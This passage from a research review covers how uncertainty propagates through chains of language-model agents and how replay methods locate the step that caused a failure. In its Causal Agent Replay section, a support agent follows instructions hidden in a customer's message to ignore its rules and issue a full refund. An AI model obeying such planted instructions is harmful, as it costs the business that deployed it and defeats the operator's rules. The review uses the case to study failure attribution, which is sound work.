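where y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decision that the program carried out at that earlier step, y⁽ⁿ⁾ are the candidates, and d is how much two decisions differ in wording. K is a weight that shrinks quickly as d grows. If the candidates were nearly identical, the later steps inherit little. The program adds up both parts, corrects for the length of the run and averages over the runs.

The estimate uses only the candidates from the earlier step, so it carries uncertainty forward even to a later step that doesn't depend on them. And because d compares wording, two phrasings of the same search count as disagreement.

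Duan and colleagues tested UProp on Linux computer tasks and on questions that require several Wikipedia searches. Using five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, they compared it with seven methods designed for single answers, averaging those methods' scores over the steps. They reported AUROC, which measures how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones. On the Linux tasks, UProp averaged 0.771 and the best rival 0.748. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, UProp averaged 0.628 and the best rival 0.593, so even the better method was not far above guessing. On each benchmark, UProp scored below a rival for one of the five models.

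Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, and leaving out the step's own part lowered it by 1.1 to 7.4 points. The inherited share was small in the first few steps and dominated the later ones. Some of that growth occurs because each new step adds another term to the sum.

### PropUQ-MAS: following the messages that agents accept

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, deal with a problem that UProp leaves open, namely that an agent may reject what it receives. They treat every output as a point in a network and draw a link from each message to each output that used it. The chance that output v is wrong is

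r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) · Π(1 − α(p, v) · r(p))

Here u(v) is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, r(p) is the accumulated risk of an incoming message p, and α(p, v) is the chance that the agent accepts that message if it is wrong. The product runs over all incoming messages. An output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong message.

The method first estimates u(v), either from the probabilities of the words the model produced or by asking the agent how sure it is. It then asks the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much it relied on each message, and uses the rating as α. The program can update r(v) as soon as each agent finishes, without extra runs.

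For the Georgia team, the formula gives a 20.0% chance of error after the first agent, then 21.6%, 23.2% and 24.7% after the next three, which matches the 75% chance of a correct report. But the formula is accurate only if the agents report their inputs honestly. If the first agent reported only a 2% chance of a misreading, the final figure would be 8%. If every later agent claimed to rely only half on what it received, the final figure would be 6%. In both cases, the actual risk of a misreading would still be 20%.

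One of the paper's cases shows how a mistake moves down a chain. In a school maths problem, one-third of 36 sunbathing penguins swim away and "another one-third" go into a cave, so 12 remain. The planning agent gets this right. A critic then suggests that the second third might mean a third of the 24 left, which would leave 16. The next two agents adopt this reading.

| Agent | Own uncertainty | Acceptance of the previous message | Accumulated uncertainty |
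|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Critic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Refiner | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Solver | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The solver reported a 10% chance of error because its arithmetic was consistent with the plan it had received.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on school maths, medical exam questions and short Python programs, using four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each team had four agents. The baselines were the last agent's word probabilities and its stated confidence, each used alone. The median AUROC gain for final answers was about 7%. For a chain of Qwen3-8B agents answering the medical questions, the method raised AUROC from 0.754 to 0.842 with word probabilities and from 0.600 to 0.791 with stated confidence. It did worse than the baselines in a few settings.

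The paper also reports a 41% median gain in the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well accuracy improves when one discards the most uncertain outputs first. That percentage makes the improvement look larger than it is because many baselines were close to zero. In one case the ratio rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

When an incoming message was wrong, agents repeated its error 5% of the time if they gave it the lowest acceptance ratings and 97% of the time if they gave it the highest. But setting every rating to 1 lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the gain came from including upstream uncertainty rather than from the ratings.

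Liu and colleagues also tested longer chains and, separately, more agents reporting to one summariser. PropUQ-MAS beat stated confidence at every size they tried. In the Georgia team's formula, risk grows with chain length. With full acceptance and a 2% error rate per step, it would reach 47% after 20 later steps.

The PropUQ-MAS paper compares its method directly with UProp on the medical questions. A chain running UProp scored 0.650 and took 11.3 seconds per question, while PropUQ-MAS with word probabilities took 1.3 seconds. UProp's code was not available, so the comparison used a reimplementation, and UProp's developers might have got better results.

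The formula can also overstate risk when messages share a cause. Suppose three agents inherit the first agent's reading of "Georgia", each adds a 2% error rate, and a fourth agent combines their work and fully accepts it. PropUQ-MAS gives a risk of 53% because it counts the shared reading three times. If any single error would spoil the report, the true risk is 26%. The aviation teams would have the same problem if they passed on marginal distributions and lost the shared input.

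### Signals that work poorly

UProp and PropUQ-MAS both start from an agent's confidence in single steps. Lin and colleagues tested such confidence signals on recorded runs and found several of them unreliable. They did not run either method, so their results apply more to the methods' inputs than to the methods themselves.

Even perfect confidence at each step doesn't determine the confidence of the whole chain. Suppose two steps both succeed if one coin lands heads. Each has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the true chance is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

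P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the correct chance of an error-free run only when ρ, the correlation between errors at different steps, is zero. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores in up to 50 steps, multiplying the true success rates of the steps gave a 14% chance of getting through all 50 without a mistake. The actual share of error-free runs was 27%, because mistakes cluster in the same runs.

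Agents' overconfidence causes a larger error in the opposite direction. In chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, averaged 0.16–0.20 per step. Multiplying the agents' overconfident estimates raised it to 0.36–0.53 for the chain.

In ALFWorld, the researchers also asked the agents at every step how likely they were to finish the task. They compared the answers with a baseline that used only the step number.

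| Signal | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.293 |

A monitor relying on the Llama agent's forecasts would have done worse than one that guessed. The step number predicted failure well because failing runs tend to use up all 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, the two agents overestimated their chances of success by 42 and 83 percentage points. When an agent made its first mistake, its average stated confidence in that action was about 85%, but only 8–10% of those runs succeeded.

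A stronger model did not remove the problem. On the same 300 HotpotQA questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). Gemini's forecasts were still better than the step number at separating right runs from wrong ones. Averaging over all steps can also hide errors. Qwen was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

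Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method with a baseline that uses only the step number. UProp's published comparison lacks that baseline, so some of its advantage on tasks of varying length could reflect length.

### How the arrangement of agents changes error growth

Liu and colleagues measured how well their method detected errors in three arrangements: a chain, a group of specialists reporting to a summariser, and a network in which all agents exchange messages. These results do not show how fast errors grow.

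Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how errors grow by comparing single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams whose agents worked in parallel without communicating amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. A coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. This fits the Georgia example, in which separate readings help only if someone compares them. But a coordinator that misreads the request would still pass the mistake to every agent.

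Central coordination improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts, but every multi-agent arrangement did 39–70% worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depends on the last.

### Finding the assumption behind the doubt

UProp and PropUQ-MAS estimate whether the final answer is uncertain, but they only partly identify which assumption makes it so. UProp has a separate term for each earlier step, and a large term suggests that the uncertainty comes from that step. With PropUQ-MAS, one can set a single agent's own uncertainty to zero and recalculate. In the penguin problem, doing this for the critic lowers the final uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.32, while doing it for any other agent leaves it at about 0.7. Lin and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Donaldson and colleagues that links the stages of a search-and-answer system in a network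 of probabilities and estimates the chance that each stage is at fault.

The critic stands out only because it reported a 75% chance of being wrong. If it had reported 10%, the calculation would not have singled it out. Sampling can miss errors in a similar way. Suppose a model always takes "Georgia" to mean the American state, and is wrong for one request in five. All ten of UProp's candidates would then agree, and the estimated uncertainty would be close to zero for every request, including the ones the model gets wrong. The model, the prompt and any shared instructions are also the same in every sample, so they are frozen inputs like Uber's rule for discarding tracks.

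A single uncertainty score can also combine doubts that need different remedies. An agent that is unsure whether the manager meant the state or the country of Georgia should ask the manager, and one that lacks the sales figures should search for them. A high score or a suspect step doesn't prove that a particular decision caused the error. Proving that requires changing the decision and re-running the steps after it.

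## Re-running an agent's work to find the decisive step

Replay means re-running a recorded chain from a chosen step after changing or resampling that step. It takes work to set up, so researchers first tried the easier method of giving a language model the transcript of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure.

### Reading the transcript

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a benchmark for finding the decisive step. They collected failed runs from 127 teams of agents, and three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent and step responsible. The experts looked for the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, which the paper calls the decisive error. They spent 84 hours labelling and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

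Language models named the right agent 53.5% of the time when they read the whole transcript at once. They named the right step 14.2% of the time when they read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Picking a step at random would be right about 12% of the time on average, with better odds on the algorithm-assembled teams, whose runs have at most ten steps, than on a hand-built team whose runs have up to 130. The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on transcripts of more than 90 steps.

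Newer models do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna named the right step in 32% of the algorithm-assembled runs and 19% of the hand-built ones. *ReCast*'s own method, which trains a small network on a language model's internal state as the model reads the transcript, reached 45% and 33%. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reports 46% and 29%. The *ReCast* method also scored 91% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but only after training on other runs from the same benchmark. A team debugging a new chain rarely has labelled failures to train on.

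Uncertain labels limit these scores. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and doubted the labels of 14. Nine of the 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own errors, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the cases with firm labels and 7% of the others. A decisive error is defined by what would have happened after a different action, but the experts had to judge this by reading the runs.

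### Going back to a step and running forward

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses experiments to find the decisive step. In one example, a customer sends a support agent a message with hidden instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but that step only carries out the decision from the step before.

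Shah's program records every input that could vary between runs, including the model's replies and the results that tools return. It can then restore the exact information the agent had at any step and sample the agent's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. The agent then makes its own new decision at each later step.

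A language model's choices are partly random, so a single re-run proves little. The program instead re-runs the agent many times from the same point, calculates the share of bad outcomes, and compares it with the recorded run, with a confidence interval for the difference. The basic test is redrawing, which samples the agent's choice again with the same model and input. Any change in the outcome therefore shows how much depended on the choice the agent happened to make.

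### Why an irrelevant early step shows an effect

Suppose that when the support agent reads the malicious message, it decides to issue a refund 30% of the time, and no other step affects the result. In the recorded run, it issued the refund.

| Step redrawn | Chance of a refund | Drop from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2. Decides to refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| 3. Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
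| 4. Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, because redrawing it also redraws everything after it, including the decision. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. This "point of commitment" is step 2 here, and redrawing any later step would not save the run.

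With too few re-runs, the rule can pick too early a step. If redrawing a later step would save the run one time in twenty, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 redraws would save it, and the rule would then miss that step.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses the same problem by subtracting a baseline. It replaces one action, lets the agent continue five times and records the success rate. It then does the same with the agent's original action in place and subtracts that success rate from the first. In the refund example, this comparison shows that the lookup has no effect. The agent issues the refund 30% of the time whether the lookup is redrawn or kept, provided the later steps are redrawn in both cases. When the decision is redrawn, the agent issues the refund 30% of the time, compared with 100% when the decision is kept.

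An early step can also affect the result entirely through later steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which adopts Shah's five operations, separates a step's direct effect from its effect on what later steps choose to do. In the previous section's example, the agent that misread "Georgia" wrote none of the sales report, so its direct effect on the text was close to zero, but every re-run that keeps the misreading gives the wrong report.

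### When two steps fail together

The point-of-commitment rule identifies one step, but some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose this happened in a recorded run, and each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn.

| Steps held at their recorded actions | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91, so this test counts part of the effect twice. Measuring each step while the other is redrawn undercounts instead. Holding one step fixed then raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, an effect of 0.21, so the two effects add up to only 0.42.

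The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Start with both steps redrawn, then hold them at their recorded actions one after the other, and credit each with the increase it causes. If step 1 comes first, it gets 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 and step 2 gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In the other order, the credits swap. Averaged over both orders, each step gets

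(0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455

and the two values add up to exactly 0.91.

Shah built this case into a synthetic model with a third, irrelevant step, and the program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0, with a total of 0.909. The method recovered the known answer, but three steps with independent errors are much simpler than a real agent's run.

A run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations of held and redrawn steps, so the program samples random orders of the steps, pairs each order with its reverse, and stops when it reaches its budget. It re-estimates a combination's failure rate each time the combination comes up, because reusing a stored estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

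Although the two steps share the credit equally, making either one reliable would prevent this failure, so a developer could fix only the easier one.

### Putting something better in the step

Redrawing the agent's action, like UProp's sampling, cannot find a mistake that the agent always makes, because every redraw repeats it. Other methods replace the action with a better one, but they need a source for the better action.

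*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) goes through a failed run step by step. At each step a language model proposes three minimal corrections, and the program marks the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

| Benchmark | Failures | Repaired | How the method checked a repair |
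|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 330 | 52.4% | A language model predicted the outcome |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% | The program ran |
| Hard web-search questions | 146 | 21.9% | A language model predicted the outcome |
| Medical web-search questions | 335 | 44.5% | A language model predicted the outcome |

Only the programming tasks had a check that did not depend on a language model's judgement. Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 repairs on each web-search benchmark by hand, and lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The model that proposed the corrections saw the correct answer but was told not to use it directly. When the model did not see the answer, the share of its proposals that worked on the hard web-search questions fell from 63% to 41%.

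The method also caused some of the failures itself, because it requires the agent to write its work in a structured format. In that format the agent solved 75% of the maths problems, compared with 88% when the same model answered freely. The repairs raised the agent's score to 88%. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, but its edits were larger, which makes it harder to tell which step was wrong.

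DoVer, the method of Ma and colleagues, edits instructions in teams of agents where a coordinator plans the work and sends messages to the others. A language model reads the transcript, divides it into separate attempts and guesses what went wrong in each. The program then returns to a saved checkpoint, changes the coordinator's message or plan, and re-runs the rest three times. This turned 17.6% of failed attempts into successes on the two sets of questions taken from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on school maths.

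DoVer also records when a guess is wrong. On 99 attempts at one set of the harder questions, re-running confirmed the guess in 16 cases, partly confirmed it in 5, refuted it in 21 and was inconclusive in 57. Often the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. In one case the coordinator told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. When the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

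*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to produce training data. A language model that knows the correct solution starts at the first step of a failed run, substitutes a corrected action and re-runs the rest. If the run still fails, the model moves to the next step. The first substitution that succeeds marks the decisive error. The researchers also took successful runs and corrupted one step in each to create failures with a known cause. With more than 2,000 labelled failures from both sources, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive error by reading transcripts.

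The trained model named the right step in 20.7% of the hand-built runs in Who&When, and in 37–43% of the algorithm-assembled ones, depending on whether it was given the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model with no such training, scored 17–19% and 39–41%. In one example, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales. The trained model traced the wrong answer to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for that appeared only at step 11.

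| Method | Change to the step | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Redraws the action | Could the same agent have avoided the failure here? |
| CausalFlow | Makes a minimal correction | Can a small fix here save the run? |
| DoVer | Edits the coordinator's message or plan | Would a better instruction here save the run? |
| AgenTracer | Substitutes a corrected action | What is the earliest step where the right action saves the run? |

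A successful repair shows that changing a step could have saved the run, but not that the step caused the failure. The agent might have recovered by chance, and neither CausalFlow's rule nor DoVer's subtracts the success rate of an unedited re-run. If unedited re-runs succeed 20% of the time, three attempts at repairing an irrelevant step would include at least one success 49% of the time. DoVer's requirement of two successes in three lowers this to about 10%.

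There may also be no single decisive step. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied conversations in which users reveal a task piece by piece. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. Of 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model got the whole task in one request, 151 improved after at least one of these edits, and 100 of those improved after edits at several positions.

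### From a step to an assumption

A decisive step may only be where an upstream assumption took effect. Suppose the agents' instructions say "assume that places are in the United States". The first agent's reading of "Georgia" would then be the step that decides the result, but the operator would have to change the instructions to fix the problem. Re-running the step doesn't test the instructions, because they stay the same in every run.

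Shah's other operations can change the assumption itself. Editing the history can remove a rule, replacing a tool's result changes a data point, and switching the model changes a setting. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes the data in a search agent by deleting one of the ten documents that a search returned and re-running the agent from that step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* rejects deleting whole steps because that puts the agent in a situation that would not normally arise, but a list of nine documents is much closer to an ordinary search result.

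Changing an assumption in one run gives little evidence about its effect in general. To estimate its share of the variance, an operator can take many recorded runs, return to the same step in each, and continue from there several times with each version of the suspected input, keeping everything else the same.

Suppose an operator has 100 recorded requests about Georgia and ignores errors at later steps. Without the line about the United States, the first agent reads any request correctly 80% of the time.

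| Meaning of "Georgia" | Requests | Right with the line | Right without the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American state | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| The country | 20 | 0% | 80% |

The overall success rate is 80% in both versions, so the line's first-order index is zero and comparing overall success rates would show no effect. For a single request, the variance between the two versions is the square of half the difference in their success rates. This is 0.01 for requests about the state and 0.16 for requests about the country, and the average over all requests is 0.04. If a right report counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The line therefore accounts for 25% of the variance, entirely through its interaction with the meaning of the request. Among requests about the country, it accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

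Random variation inflates such estimates. If the line had no effect and the operator ran each version five times per request, the line would still appear to account for about 10% of the variance on average. To find how much to subtract, the operator can run the unchanged version in two batches and compare them in the same way.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared the effects of changing the model and changing the harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, tools and retries. Evaluations often hold the harness fixed. On long coding tasks, changing the harness produced an average variance of 18.48 squared percentage points in the success rate, while changing the model produced 2.37. In six of nine comparisons, a different harness reversed the ranking of two models. The ratio of the two variances depends on which harnesses and models the study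 included, but a developer who looked for the faulty step inside only one harness would miss this source of variation.

### Identical runs with different results

An agent may act differently when re-run, even if nothing has been changed. Companies that host models process many requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, so a model may answer differently even with its randomness set to zero. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replayed model chooses the same action as before. A model run locally with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, repeated its actions exactly.

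*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of the same agent on 100 tasks, with the same prompts and randomness set to zero. The first run succeeded on 88 tasks and the second on 91. Six tasks went from success to failure and nine from failure to success, so 15 outcomes changed although the total changed by only three. An average over many tasks can be fairly stable even when the results for single tasks are much less so, and a search for a decisive step depends on the result for a single task.

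*ReasonBENCH* (2025) fits this pattern. Across its repeated runs on reasoning tests, differences between whole repeats explained about 1% of the variance, while about a quarter had no identifiable cause. Random changes on individual questions would probably be part of that unexplained quarter.

Replay results also vary between runs. Li and colleagues selected the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it two more times. Only 43 of the 60 edits fell into the same class (helpful, harmful or neither) all three times. On one model, they also found that 219 edits scored on average 0.085 higher than unedited replays, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the benefit was not just luck, although 35 of the edits scored lower than an unedited replay. CausalFlow's repairs varied less, fixing 7, 8 and 6 of 12 failed maths problems in three attempts.

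### Real tools and the price of re-running

Replaying the support agent with a working payment tool would issue a new refund each time. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) add two more obstacles to replay: hidden state and external services that change between runs. A text log is not enough to restore these, so an operator needs a snapshot of the whole environment. Like Uber's recorded sensor data, the log also contains no results for actions the agent did not take in the original run. Li and colleagues kept the users' recorded messages unchanged, so their estimates leave out how people would have reacted to a different reply.

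Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When transcripts because the transcripts contain only the agents' messages. They had to rerun the tasks with a checkpoint saved at every step, and adding checkpoints to two existing agent frameworks took considerable engineering.

Re-running also takes a lot of computation. Redrawing each step of a 30-step run 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, means running 9,300 steps, as many as in 310 complete runs. CausalFlow's main experiments cost about $85 in model fees, or about 15 cents per successful repair, but the tasks were short and on three of the four benchmarks a language model predicted the outcome. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce the computation by predicting which events would prove most influential in a replay. The method uses the recorded messages,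 tool calls, memory use and signs of uncertainty to give the operator a ranked list of events to replay within a fixed budget.

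## A procedure for finding a dominant assumption in a running chain

In most of the cases so far, a crash, an implausible figure or a public dispute showed investigators where to start. An operator whose chain seems to work has no such clue, and testing every assumption thoroughly would take too many runs. The procedure below starts with work that needs no runs and uses each result to shorten the list for the next step. The table shows the effort required for a chain with 60 listed assumptions, ten of which survive the screening in step 2.

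| Step | Runs of the chain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | None | Assumptions that nobody remembers making |
| 2. Screen the list | 610 | The exact share of the variance behind each input |
| 3. Estimate the indices | 12,000 | Anything off the list or still frozen |
| 4. Run flip tests and value the information | 21, plus about 7 for each flip | Flips that need several changes at once |
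| 5. Re-test after a change | About 200 | Situations outside the test cases |

### Step 1: list the assumptions

The later steps can vary only what is on the list, so it needs a row for each value, data source, built-in rule and setting. Each row should show where the item came from, who owns it and which stages use it. For the clothing shop, part of the list might look like this.

| Assumption | Source | Owner | Stages affected | Frozen? |
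|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity of 1.2 | Last year's sales | Forecasting team | All three | Yes |
| Sales over the past ten days | Till records | IT team | All three | No |
| A deeper discount never lowers demand | Forecasting code | Unknown | All three | Yes |
| The only possible discount is 20% | Pricing code | Pricing team | Pricing, purchasing | Yes |
| Allowance for late deliveries | Supplier contract | Purchasing team | Purchasing | No |

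The fourth column has to include indirect effects, because the elasticity affects the order even though the purchasing tool has no field for it. To find the frozen inputs, the operator can ask, for each input, when anyone last ran the chain with a different value. For a team of language-model agents, the list should also include the model version, the prompts, any shared instructions and the harness.

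This step takes only staff time, but the list of assumptions can get long. In the early 2000s, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, calculated that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. The ministry had asked it to assume that the link between power lines and leukaemia was causal. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how other researchers later examined the calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which RIVM's report had not stated. A workshop that included RIVM's own experts ranked the assumptions by their likely influence and scored how well founded each one was, which they called its "pedigree".

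The assumptions with the most influence had the weakest pedigree. Those that the workshop found most problematic lay upstream of RIVM's calculation, in figures that RIVM had taken from other disciplines, such as the relative risks from pooled epidemiological studies.

An operator can add a pedigree score to each row and first test the assumptions that look both influential and poorly founded. The operator should use the scores to order the tests but should not remove rows based on them, because experts have trouble predicting interactions, as Butler and colleagues found with DICE.

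### What bank supervisors expect

Banks often feed the output of one model into another, and their supervisors have written guidance about it. On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, they describe sound practice as assessing the risk of each model and of all models in aggregate. Aggregate risk includes dependencies among models and shared assumptions, data or methods. The agencies also describe keeping an inventory of models as common practice, and think it should hold enough information to understand both kinds of risk.

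None of this is required, and the agencies do not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it could exclude a cut-off that someone typed in between two models. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing, so each bank has to decide on its own controls for them.

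According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC (2026) also has a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". It includes extensions to model risk management and sample risk tiers for agents.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, asks for more in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23. Since May 2024, the principles have applied to banks approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Each of these banks should keep a firm-wide inventory that helps it find every direct and indirect dependency between models. The inventory should record each model's assumptions and the range of data within which the bank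 expects it to work. The bank should also document each model's owner and users.

The PRA also says that a bank that adjusts a "feeder model", whose output is another model's input, should assess the effect on related models and warn their owners and users. If the adjustment is material, independent validators should examine it for both models. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex fixed rules that affect business decisions. An April 2026 amendment, set out in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), did not change these clauses.

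An operator outside banking could use the British list almost unchanged. But the sensitivity tests the PRA describes apply to one model at a time, so a bank could run them and still not know which assumption dominates the final output of a chain.

### Step 2: screen a long list with the Morris method

Most inputs in a long list usually have little effect, and the Morris method, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, finds them with relatively few runs. The analyst first rescales each input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, then picks a random starting point and changes one input by a fixed step Δ. The elementary effect of input i is the change in the output per unit of the input:

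EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xₖ)] / Δ

The analyst leaves the input at its new value and changes the next one, until all k inputs have changed once. This path takes k + 1 runs. Repeating this from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs and gives r elementary effects for every input. With 60 inputs and ten paths, that is 610 runs. Because the starting points vary, the method can detect interactions that a one-at-a-time test would miss.

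For each input, μ* is the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs, and σ is their standard deviation. A large σ means that the effect varies across the input space, either because the input interacts with others or because the response is curved.

Ignoring the signs matters when an input helps in some cases and hurts in others. In the replay example, the instruction to assume places are in the United States raised the success rate by 0.2 for 80% of the requests about Georgia and lowered it by 0.8 for the other 20%. The ordinary average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but μ* is 0.32 and σ is 0.4. An operator who looked only at the ordinary average would drop the instruction from the list.

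For rows on the list that aren't numbers, an operator can switch a built-in rule on and off, as in the self-driving example, or drop one group of data at a time, as Hsiang's team did with countries. For agents, replaying from a saved step avoids repeating the earlier ones. If different teams own the stages, they can reweight stored runs, as the aviation engineers did.

If the chain contains a language model, random variation in its output also produces apparent effects unrelated to the inputs. For example, if the outputs of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 and Δ is ⅔, an input with no influence would have a μ* of about 0.17. The simplest remedy is to add a dummy input that the chain doesn't use and to distrust any input whose μ* is no higher than the dummy's.

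The Morris method ranks inputs but doesn't give each input's share of the variance, and with only a few paths it can miss an effect that appears in a small part of the range. Keeping a doubtful input is therefore safer than dropping it.

### How CovidSim's 940 inputs became 19

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation developed at Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government to suppress COVID-19 in March 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs and reported that the output was most sensitive to 19 of them. This does not mean they tested all 940 and found the other 921 unimportant.

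They first cut the list to 60, partly on the advice of CovidSim's developers. Many of the other inputs, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. The researchers then varied the 60 in three exploratory studies, one for inputs describing the control measures, one for the disease, and one for the geography and contact patterns. They used dimension-adaptive sampling rather than the Morris method. Dimension-adaptive sampling adds runs mostly along the inputs that seem to affect the output. The 19 inputs that received extra runs at least once went into the final study.

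The 19 are therefore the most important inputs among the 60 that the team varied. The exploratory stage could have missed an input that matters only in combination with one from another group. Edeling and colleagues published the full list with the developers' reasons for including or excluding each input, so others can check the choices. A Morris screen of all 940 inputs with ten paths would have taken 9,410 runs, compared with 6,000 for the team's final study.

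That study ran 3,000 simulations for each of two scenarios. Three inputs explained roughly 50% of the variance in deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other. They were the latent period (the time between infection and becoming infectious), the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolate. Interactions between inputs accounted for no more than 10–20% of the variance.

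To measure how much the model magnified uncertainty, the researchers also divided the average relative spread of the output (its standard deviation over its mean) by the average relative spread of the inputs. The ratio was about 3 in one scenario and 2 in the other, and the statement that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty by up to 300% comes from the higher figure. At a ratio of 3, inputs with a typical spread of 10% would give predicted deaths a spread of 30%. This need not mean that the code is fragile, because a model that simply multiplied nine independent inputs with the same small spread would also have a ratio of about 3, the square root of nine.

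Each scenario fixed some of the most important assumptions, namely the reproduction number R₀, which is the average number of people that one person infects at the start of an epidemic, and the numbers of intensive-care cases that switched the restrictions on and off. In the scenario with an R₀ of 2.4 and strict triggers, the average predicted death toll was almost double the 8,700 that the Imperial team had published. The actual toll was much higher, and the distribution of predictions did not capture it well in either scenario. Edeling and colleagues conclude that the results are very sensitive to the choice of scenario and state that their indices hold only for the fixed values.

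### Step 3: estimate the indices of the survivors

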